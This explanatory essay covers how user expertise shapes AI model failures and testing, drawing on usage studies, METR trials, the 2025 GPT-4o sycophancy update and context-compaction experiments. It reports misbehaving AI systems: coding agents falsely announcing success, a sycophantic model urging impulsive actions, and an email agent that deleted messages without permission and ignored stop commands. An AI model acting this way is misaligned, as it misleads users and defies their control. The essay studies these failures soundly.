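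More skilled users succeed more often, at least in coding. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to rate each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the ratings on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they tended to correct the agent or it tended to correct them. Other classifiers assessed whether the session had succeeded. To count as a "verified success", a session also needed hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or explicit confirmation from the user.

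| | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Session abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

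"Trouble" means clear evidence that something went wrong, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. An abandoned session is one that failed without producing any code. Anthropic compared only sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, and separated people in software jobs from everyone else, so the differences aren't simply a result of experts choosing easier tasks. Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, and deep mastery of the subject adds little more.

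Part of the gap in verified success may come from the way Anthropic measured it. Asking the agent to run tests makes the classifier more likely to rate a user as expert, and it also produces the passing tests that verified success requires. Anthropic notes a similar problem with managers, who had the highest verified success of any large occupation. They may direct agents well, or they may be more likely to say when they have got what they wanted. Experts still do better on partial success, which depends less on that kind of evidence.

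Experts also get more work out of each message. Their prompts led to about 3,200 words of output, compared with 600 for novices, and more than twice as many actions. The difference is much smaller after Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model. With those adjustments, each step up the scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output, compared with 2.4 and 5.3 times before adjustment.

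The 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each. The sample is large enough to compare different kinds of sessions, but it has too few sessions per person to show how individuals change with practice.

Tenure comes closer to measuring practice. Anthropic's March 2026 report used conversations from one week in February. High-tenure users succeeded more often, by about 3 points within the same narrow task and about 4 points after further controls for the model, the type of use and the country. So their advantage doesn't come merely from bringing different tasks or choosing a better model.

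Learning is the most obvious explanation, but the controls don't rule out that early adopters were different from the start or that unsuccessful users left. Departures could produce a gap even if nobody learned anything. For example, if half of a group of newcomers succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other half in 50%, the group averages 55%. If the less successful half give up within six months, those who stay average 60%, which is 5 points higher than a similar group of newcomers. To separate the explanations, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first week and count those who quit.

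The effect of experience on behaviour also varies by product. In Claude Code, experienced users give the model more control through automatic approval. In the ordinary chat product, they are less likely to hand over a whole task in one instruction and more likely to work through it with the model step by step. A tester who is experienced in one product might use the other like a beginner.

### More success and more visible failure

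The June study and Potts and Sudhof's study of ChatGPT transcripts seem to contradict each other. In the June study, 23% of novices' Claude Code sessions with a clear goal did not reach even partial success, compared with 8 or 9% of sessions by users at intermediate level or above. But Potts and Sudhof found more signs of failure in the transcripts of the most fluent users.

Anthropic measured how sessions ended, while Potts and Sudhof counted failures along the way. A conversation can contain a failure and still end well, particularly if the user spots the problem and has it fixed. Anthropic also compared similar tasks, whereas the fluent ChatGPT users brought much harder ones.

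The most fluent users also react to a larger share of their failures than the least fluent users do. Potts and Sudhof call a failure invisible if the user gives no overt sign that anything is wrong. Among the least fluent users 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent. Combined with the overall failure rates (24% for the least fluent users, 64% for the most fluent), these shares imply that roughly 50% of the most fluent users' transcripts contain a visible failure, against 3 or 4% for the least fluent. Invisible failures appear in about 14% of the most fluent users' transcripts and 21% of the least fluent users', so the most fluent users' higher failure rate comes entirely from failures they reacted to.

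In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a study of 100,000 conversations from the same public collection, 79% of failures were invisible, meaning that the user didn't overtly react. Replacing the original answers with ones from three newer models led to far fewer failures, but most were still invisible.

Complaints and logs can therefore mislead anyone looking for expert-only failures. A failure may look expert-only because only skilled users object to it, even though everyone encounters it. To tell whether only experts encounter a failure, a developer has to judge the output in both novices' and experts' sessions rather than rely on users' reactions.

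So more skill doesn't mean more failures overall, and in coding it seems to mean fewer sessions that end badly. Some failures could still affect only experts. A fault that ruins 1 in 200 skilled sessions would add half a percentage point to skilled users' failure rate, leaving most of their 14-point advantage. Skilled users can also meet more failures in a week because they run more sessions. Someone who runs 25 sessions a week and fails in 8.5% of them has about two bad sessions a week, while a novice who runs two and fails in 23% of them has about one every two weeks.

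### Which failures go with which users

Potts and Sudhof compared users at different fluency levels across eight recurring types of invisible failure. Their data consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it has little bearing on what happens when somebody runs five agents or lets one work unattended for an hour.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of coding agents' failures. Tang, Chen and colleagues used a language model to go through 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, gave a false account of its own work in 23%, typically by announcing success too early, and wrote faulty code in 18%. An episode could belong to more than one category.

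Tang and colleagues compared agents that run inside a code editor with agents that developers operate by typing commands in a terminal, but did not divide the episodes by the developer's skill. Broken instructions made up 49% of episodes in the terminal and 32% in editors, while faulty code made up 8% and 23%. Terminal sessions could also be much longer, with 59 user messages at the 95th percentile, compared with 25 in editors. Some terminal users are probably more skilled, but the two settings also involve different agents and different tasks, and Tang and colleagues warn against treating the setting as the cause of these differences. Their method, like user complaints, misses any failure that a developer silently fixed or never noticed.

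Anthropic has ratings of expertise and success but has published no breakdown of failure types by expertise. Its privacy system also makes rare types hard to find. When the company groups similar activities for its autonomy study, the system drops any group with too few customers, so a workflow that only a few experts follow would not appear in the results.

Nobody seems to have linked the expertise of agent users to the failures they meet, although the material exists. Tang and colleagues' data includes 5,785 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and they have published their failure labels. Anthropic used sessions from SWE-chat to illustrate its expertise scale. A researcher could rate the expertise in Tang and colleagues' SWE-chat sessions and see which failures go with it. The sample would still consist of early adopters, and may include too few true novices to show that novices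 "almost never" meet a given failure.

### How fast heavy use spreads

Measurements of heavy use go out of date quickly. Johnston and colleagues estimated how long an experienced person would need, without AI, to do what Codex users asked for. The share of active individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For requests estimated at an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

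These estimates come from a small language model applied to 0.1% of individual accounts, all belonging to users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The researchers checked the model against 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and were generally longer. Contest problems are meant to take minutes or a few hours, so the check doesn't establish how well the model identifies a full day's work. If the model overestimates by about the same amount every month, the upward trend is more reliable than either percentage.

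The measure also mixes ambition with frequency of use, because a user needs only one large request to count. Suppose 1% of all requests are worth eight hours. A person who sends 2 requests a month then has about a 2% chance of sending a large one, and a person who sends 30 has a 26% chance. A fifteenfold increase in requests per user could therefore produce the whole rise without anybody becoming more ambitious. Some of the rise probably comes from people using Codex more often, though growth on that scale is unlikely to explain all of it.

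Other measures moved in the same direction. The share of Codex users who used a skill in a given week rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June, during a half-year in which the number of weekly users grew more than fivefold. So many new users would normally lower that share. In SWE-chat, which doesn't depend on either company's logs, Baumann and colleagues found that sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project rose from under 20% of all sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months. Handing over that much work doesn't require skill, so heavy use may be spreading faster than expertise.

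The quickest change was among people who don't write software for a living. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff barely used Codex in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20% of their output tokens, and less than a month later it produced 75%. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time, so other employers may see a slower shift. But a test panel matched to those departments in January would have included almost nobody who worked the way their staff did in May.

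## Who tests AI models, and what a tester's skill changes

People who test AI models are more skilled than users in some ways and less skilled in others. Employees of AI companies use agents far more intensively than most customers do, but as a group they know fewer trades. A subject expert who takes part in a test may know the trade thoroughly but have hardly used agents.

### Who the testers are

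Crowdworkers, who take short paid jobs online, typically test AI by rating answers or choosing the better of two. Developers also contract subject experts, such as physicians or lawyers, to write questions, check reference answers and grade results. Both groups can do this work without using the system themselves.

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, asked 47 people from seven professions to score ten models' answers to 62 questions. Each person scored 620 answers against reference answers that at least two subject experts had approved. Differences between raters accounted for only about 9% of the variation in scores, compared with 41% for differences between models. This doesn't show that it hardly matters who does the testing, because the researchers had calibrated the raters to score alike. Everyone also judged the same finished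 answers, so no rater could have led a model into a failure or helped it recover from one.

Some staff at AI companies test models formally. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that experienced model designers spend "significant time" with each new ChatGPT model before launch. They are very familiar with the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The account doesn't give the number of hours or describe how these testers use AI in their own work.

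Other employees test a model by using it in their own work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety testing, the company ran evaluations that could block internal use of the model, then restricted access for an initial period before more staff could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. A sample of that size has at least a 95% chance of including any given failure that occurs in at least 1 in 18,000 such tasks, but it cannot include failures that arise only in work nobody at OpenAI does.

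Outside evaluators include specialist companies, nonprofits and individuals who look for weaknesses. Much of their work that developers report consists of attacks. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran internal evaluations and had people inside and outside the company attack the model, a company executive says in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The outside attacks took over 1,000 hours, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Readers can't tell from this total, or from the 2,700 hours that AECL reported for the Therac-25, how long any session lasted or how practised the testers were. The overview of OpenAI's Astra card also mentions internal and external attack tests, but it doesn't give the number of testers, their hours or their experience with AI.

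Customers with early access test models on their own work. Anthropic published comments from companies that had run their own tests on Fable 5. The payments company Stripe reported that the model had completed a very large software migration, a job no rating panel would attempt. Among testers, these customers probably most resemble skilled people doing ordinary work. But their comments appeared in a product announcement, and praise from selected customers doesn't show how often the model fails.

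OpenAI also runs A/B tests, in which it tries out updates on a small number of its users and looks at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. If the company picks these users at random, skilled users will be as scarce in the test as they are among its users overall.

Many tests have no user. A program sends the model a fixed question or task, and another program scores the result. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are more lifelike because they use conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. But the user's messages are fixed before the new model replies, so nobody can object to a bad answer or change the plan, as a simulated user could.

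OpenAI's staff use agents very heavily, but for a narrower range of work than the company's list of departments suggests. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), engineering or coding made up over a quarter of the work that employees in business functions such as finance did with Codex. Staff testing should therefore be good at finding failures in heavy, parallel software work, but it is much less likely to find failures that depend on how a hospital pharmacist or a structural engineer works. A pharmacist hired as a tester could judge the result, but might not know how to set up the session in which the failure occurs.

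### What novices and experts find

Usability researchers have compared novice and expert testers directly. In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) asked 64 people to find the faults in a printed dialogue between a bank's telephone system and a customer trying to transfer $1,000. They were 31 computer science students with no training in interface design, 19 usability specialists, and 14 "double" specialists who also knew this kind of telephone system. Together they found 16 problems.

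| | Students | Usability specialists | Double specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the problems one person found | 22% | 41% | 60% |
| People who noticed that the error message came far too late | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| People who noticed that the menu gave each number before its description | 3% | 11% | 71% |
| Share of the problems a small group found together | 51% (five people) | 87% (five people) | 90% (three people) |

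Most of the students noticed the late error message, which was a serious problem. The menu's order was a subtler problem. Callers heard "three" before hearing what it was for, so they had to remember a number they might not need. Only one of the 31 students noticed this, compared with 10 of the 14 double specialists. At those rates, a group of about 75 students would be as likely as a pair of double specialists to include someone who notices it, though this estimate is very rough because it is based on a single student.

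Every problem was visible to everyone in print, so the experiment measured whether people recognised a fault, not whether they would have triggered it. Nielsen's own first list had left out six of the 16 problems. A skilled tester can therefore be more likely to detect a fault even if the system behaves the same way for everyone.

Skill can also change which problems people run into. Kjeldskov, Skov and Stage (2010), in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Health Care*, tested seven Danish nurses twice on an electronic patient record system. They ran the first test in 2002, when the hospital was introducing the system, and the second after the nurses had used it for about two hours a day for 15 months. The nurses were already trained at the first test and did the same seven tasks both times, so the main change was in their skill with the system.

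The two rounds revealed 103 problems. The nurses met 40 of them only as beginners, 43 both times and 20 only as experienced users. The last 20 mainly involved functions, such as lists of work tasks, that the nurses hadn't used in the first round because they weren't familiar with them. A failure can therefore be limited to experts because beginners don't use the function where it occurs.

The evidence for expert-only problems is weaker than the count of 20 makes it seem. Fifteen of the 20 problems affected only one nurse, and none of the other five was critical. Seven beginners are also too few to show that beginners "almost never" meet a problem, because a problem that affects a third of all beginners would have about a 6% chance of affecting none of the seven.

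The study also supports using testers who are new to the tool. The nurses met 25 of the 27 critical problems as beginners but only 19 as experienced users. Kjeldskov and colleagues conclude that people who know the work but not the system can help identify as many critical and serious problems as skilled users can, which matters when skilled users are hard to find. Experienced users may also hide a problem by working around it, as the physicists in Panama did with the limit on shielding blocks.

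But the test conditions favoured this conclusion. Each session lasted about 45 minutes and the tasks were fixed, so the experienced nurses had little chance to show the shortcuts or combinations of functions they might have used on a busy ward. Kjeldskov and colleagues recommend testing with both groups.

### METR's experienced developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in 2025 with programmers who knew their work extremely well and the AI tool much less well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The 16 programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They completed 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of them a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with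 a built-in agent, and two Claude models of the time.

The programmers took 19% longer to complete the tasks with AI. They had expected it to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

Critics objected that the participants didn't know how to use the tool. Although 93% had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor, and METR gave them only basic training. *On METR's AI Coding RCT* calls this objection by far the strongest argument against the study and credits the entrepreneur Emmett Shear with first setting it out fully.

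Becker and colleagues had looked for such an effect and mostly failed to find one. Programmers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. The slowdown also changed little when up to the first eight of each person's AI tasks were left out, or as people gained up to about 50 hours of experience. If Cursor takes practice, they should have improved quickly during those hours. *On METR's AI Coding RCT* says that anyone raising the objection still has to explain this, but it leaves the question open.

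At first, METR's data included only one programmer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who worked about 25% faster with AI. A second participant, who had been slower with AI, later told METR that their questionnaire contained a mistake and that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Including both programmers reduces the estimated speedup to roughly zero. The trial therefore can't show whether long practice helps, and one wrong answer about experience was enough to create an apparent effect. Developers would get more reliable records of their testers' experience from usage logs than from memory.

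*Cursor makes developers less effective?*, an article in the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, identifies Quentin Anthony as the one programmer in the trial with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. He had a speedup of 38% across the trial. Anthony thinks such gains have very little to do with programming ability and depend more on whether people fall into traps that come from the model's limits and their own working habits. Avoiding those traps would be a matter of tool fluency rather than domain expertise. The newsletter also surveyed about 200 engineers and found that those with six months or less of experience with AI tools were more likely to view them negatively. But disappointed users often stop using the tools, so here too their absence can make practice look more valuable than it is.

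The slowdown also seemed larger on tasks the programmers knew well, though the evidence is only moderate. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code. Testers who knew the projects less well might have accepted more of the code and reported fewer faults. The evaluators judged the programmers to be about as good at using Cursor as the evaluators were.

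METR also asked the programmers to split up any task that would take longer than two hours. This made the comparison cleaner but left out the long tasks in which some failures build up.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The table uses figures from METR (2026), and negative numbers mean tasks took less time with AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
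|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up intervals include zero. More fundamentally, METR considers the results unreliable because more programmers were refusing to take part, as they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Participants who ran several agents at once couldn't reliably report how long each task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

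METR believes the true speedup is probably larger than it measured, but can't say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high speedups, and estimates a speedup of 20%, compared with METR's overall 6%. The gap depends largely on assumptions about people and tasks that never entered the experiment.

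METR says it is probably missing data on the most active adopters of AI, the group that matters most for expert-only failures. The same could happen in any test that stops skilled people from working as they normally do. If a test bans parallel agents or personal settings, the people who depend on them have the strongest reason to decline. Higher pay and shorter experiments might persuade some of them. METR has also considered having each programmer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would give people less reason to hold back particular tasks but more reason to refuse to take part.

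### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was wrong with a new version of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, but the company released it anyway. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

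Before the launch, the automated test results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than a few testers' vague doubts and launched the new version.

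The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

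Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its automated tests and A/B results over the testers. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, is more sympathetic to the company. It estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and notes that odd models are common and that working out what is wrong with one can be very hard.

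Anyone who talked to the model could encounter the sycophancy, so it wasn't a failure that only experts reached. The testers' skill affected what they noticed, much as it did with Nielsen's printed dialogue. Their job was to compare the model with a standard, while users in the A/B test judged whether they liked the answers.

### A few testers against a large average

A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI. Adding people reduces random error, but here the measurement was biased, because users tend to approve of a model that agrees with them.

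A tester's doubt about an update is stronger evidence of a flaw if that tester rarely doubts updates that turn out well. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious flaw, and that each tester doubts 60% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. One tester's doubt raises the probability of a flaw from 5% to about 14%, and doubts from two testers who judged independently raise it to about 32%. If flawed updates please users as much as sound ones do, a good A/B result doesn't lower that probability, however many people take part. But if the testers doubt half of all sound updates, two doubts raise the probability only to 7%. OpenAI's account doesn't report how often its testers doubted updates that turned out well. If the testers discussed the model with each other first, their doubts should also count for less than independent ones.

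An average can hide an expert-only failure even if every user rates the model accurately. Suppose that skilled users account for 2% of conversations and that an update reduces their approval from 80% to 70%, while everyone else's stays at 80%. Overall approval falls only to 79.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual significance level, an A/B test would need about 630,000 rated conversations with each version, compared with about 290 per version if it used only skilled users' ratings.

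Fable 5's safeguards may affect some users much more than others. The product passes certain biology, chemistry and computer security requests to a weaker model, which Anthropic says happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. An Anthropic executive told Axios that the safeguards could also affect some legitimate scientific and security work. If specialists in these fields accounted for 2% of sessions and got the weaker model in every one, the average could still be below 5%. Most customers would hardly notice, but a biologist might find the product far less capable than its test scores suggest.

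Averages should count for more than the concerns of a few skilled testers when the question is whether an update is better for most people and those people can judge it for themselves. The testers' concerns should outweigh the averages when they involve a fault that averages would miss, either because users like it or because few of them reach it. Even if these concerns don't decide the launch, they can show what to measure next. In April 2025, OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same personal questions and compared how readily each agreed with the user.

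OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. This policy will delay many sound updates if its testers often feel uneasy about them. The company also said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before release and give direct feedback. Volunteers are probably keener and more practised than most users, so they may find failures that an A/B test would rarely reveal, but they are unlikely to make a beginner's mistakes.

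## Failures that build up over long sessions

A tester who knows both the work and the tool can still miss a failure if the test ends too soon. Microsoft and OpenAI have both reported problems that emerged in long sessions and required no skill from the user. In February 2023, Microsoft found that its new Bing chatbot could become repetitive or drift from its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions, and it limited each session to five turns. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked better in short exchanges, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

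### How a session changes as it grows

The text in a model's context window changes in several ways as a session goes on:

1. Early instructions make up less of it. A 20-token rule is 1% of a 2,000-token history but only 0.01% of a 200,000-token one. Models also tend to underuse information in the middle of a long text.
2. Mistakes become premises. If an agent misreads a file at step 10 and writes down the wrong conclusion, step 50 may build on that conclusion without returning to the file.
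3. The model adapts to its own output. Its earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so their errors can make further errors more likely.
4. The context window fills up and the product compacts the history, usually at 90–95% of the limit. Each later summary draws on the one before, so a rule that drops out stays out unless someone repeats it.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines how a model's earlier errors affect its later steps. The model repeats a trivial step many times, looking up a number and adding it to a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the series went on, and models made more errors when the history already contained some. Larger models had the same problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the effect disappears when a model reasons in writing before it answers.

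Showing the model only its most recent turns also helped, because its input then contained fewer old errors. This works for a running total, where only the latest value matters. In ordinary work, it would also remove whatever the user said at the start.

### Instructions spread over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing code or solving maths problems, into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to have 60. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three hours instead of the correct five, and that wrong answer stays in the conversation history.

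The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores were on average 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces than when it came in one message. Rewording did not explain the drop, because models kept about 95% of their original performance when all the pieces came together in a single message. Scores in the models' best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then rely on their own earlier answers.

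Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team repeated the test, and that some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies a similar test to systems that search for documents before answering, and finds at least one model that keeps nearly all of its single-message performance. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can largely close the gap when missing information causes it, though the evidence covers only five models.

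Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much a model's own earlier replies contribute to its lower scores when a task is spread over several messages instead of given in one. The drop ranged from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for the small model Qwen3-14B. They then replayed the same user messages but replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, roughly a seventh of the average drop. Filler of the same length as the original replies raised scores just as much, so the gain didn't come from shortening the history.

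The average combines large effects in both directions. Removing the model's old replies raised scores by 22 points on tasks that require it to call other software, but lowered them by 13 on coding tasks, presumably because the earlier code was useful. On tasks where answers were either right or wrong, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Some of those reversals are probably due to chance. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their strongest single-reply changes twice more, only 43 gave the same kind of result every time.

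In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Laban and colleagues found the loss of reliability when instructions were split over just two turns, so these failures don't require a long session. They suggest that novices suffer most because they are less able to give complete instructions at the outset. Fluent users are also exposed, since they often refine a request over several turns, but they may know how to recover. When the user's last message repeated all the information, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59 to 77, compared with 93 for a single complete message. Laban's team recommends asking the model to summarise all the requests so far and starting a new chat with that summary.

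### A constant risk and a sudden start

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake at every step, however many steps it has already taken. By the detection formula, the chance of at least one mistake in n steps is 1 − 0.999^n, or about 2% for 20 steps and 63% for 1,000. Testers can use short sessions to find this kind of failure and predict how often it will occur in long ones. They need about 3,000 steps for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, whether they run 150 sessions of 20 steps or three sessions of 1,000.

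A failure that begins only at compaction behaves differently. Suppose compaction happens once, after step 600, and leads to a failure in 30% of sessions.

| Steps in the session | Constant risk of 1 in 1,000 per step | Failure that begins at compaction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% |
| 500 | 39% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 30% |

Ten thousand sessions of 500 steps would total five million steps without a single compaction failure, while just nine sessions of 1,000 steps would have a 96% chance of including at least one. Testers could have measured the Patriot's clock error within its first hour, but an instruction that will be lost at compaction remains fully intact until then.

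Researchers disagree about how well a constant risk of failure describes real agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant risk fits METR's data on agents' declining success on longer tasks, with length measured by the time a person would need. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long, because the cube root of one half is about 0.79. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

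*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that data from many different tasks can't show whether the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. If half of all tasks carry a risk of 1 in 100 per step and the other half 1 in 10,000, the average risk at the first step is about 1 in 200. After 500 steps nearly all the risky tasks have failed, so the average among those still running is about 1 in 6,000, although no task has become safer. A tester can check whether a task's own risk falls by running it many times and recording when each run fails. Someone who spends a day on one difficult job faces that job's own risk, which may not have fallen at all.

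*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), the largest experiment on delegated editing, provides a rough check on how errors build up over long sessions. It tested 19 models on real documents from 52 professional fields, such as accounting ledgers and recipes. A model made a complex edit, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by category, and was then told to undo it. A perfect model would restore the original exactly. After ten such pairs, or 20 interactions, the three best models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average.

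Each interaction was a new session in which only the documents carried over, so errors built up in the documents even without a crowded context window or compaction. About 80% of the damage came from a few large mistakes, in which a pair of edits lowered the score by at least 10 points. The table shows how many runs had at least one such mistake, and how many would be expected to have one after 20 interactions, based on the result after two, if the risk stayed constant.

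| | After 2 interactions | Predicted after 20 | Observed after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 49% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 78% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 14.9% | 80% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.5% | 87% | 61.3% |

The short test gives a useful warning but overestimates the later risk for all four models, perhaps because fragile documents fail early. It also ranks Kimi K2.5 below GPT-5, though Kimi K2.5 did better by the end. Results depend heavily on the field. Seventeen of the 19 models edited Python code with almost no loss, so a programmer testing them might conclude that long delegation is safe when it isn't for an accountant.

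Nobody checked the documents between edits. A user who knows the subject might have noticed a ruined ledger after the second edit and restored an earlier copy, so losses in real use could be smaller for careful experts than for people who accept the results without checking.

### An inbox too large for the context window

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent running on her Mac mini, to her email. In her account, which she posted on X and Willison (2026) reproduces, she had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. This had worked well on what she called her "toy inbox". Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction".

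The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue's screenshots show that she messaged it three times in three minutes from her phone, telling it to stop, but it kept going. She had to run to the Mac mini to stop it. Fortune (2026) reports that she had tried the agent in the test inbox for weeks, and that she called the episode a "rookie mistake".

It's unclear how much the agent deleted. Fortune reports that it deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it reportedly tried to delete her emails. The cause isn't completely certain either. In a later post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had earlier deleted every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive. She thought she might have missed one but hadn't worked that part out.

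Yue's test had the right user, agent and instruction, but too few emails. If compaction caused the failure, more weeks of testing on the small inbox would not have revealed it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the situation with a simulated inbox and the open model gpt-oss-120b. They ran 100 sessions, combining each of 20 random variations with five messages that asked the agent to continue but didn't give it permission to delete anything.

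| | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the user repeating the rule | 13 of 100 |

The rule survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that had lost the rule (about 37%) and in 2 of the 25 that still had it (8%). Repeating the rule more than halved the problem but didn't eliminate it.

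### What compaction removes

Failures after compaction could come from the loss of a rule or from the length of the session. Chen (2026) separated these causes in *Governance Decay*. In the tests, an agent received a workplace rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, did other work, and was then asked to do something that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke it while the full history was available. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5.

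With GLM-5.1, Chen also edited the summaries by hand. The model broke the rule in 60% of cases when he removed it from the summary, and in none when he put it back. An uncompacted history of about 5,900 tokens caused no violations, but that is short for a real agent session, so the result is little evidence about the effect of much longer histories.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same contrast in four areas of work chosen because they had produced many violations. Agents stayed within their limits in every case when the summary preserved those limits, and exceeded them in 87% of cases when it did not. The 87% figure covers only cases where the limits were already missing from the summary, so it doesn't measure how often compaction removes them.

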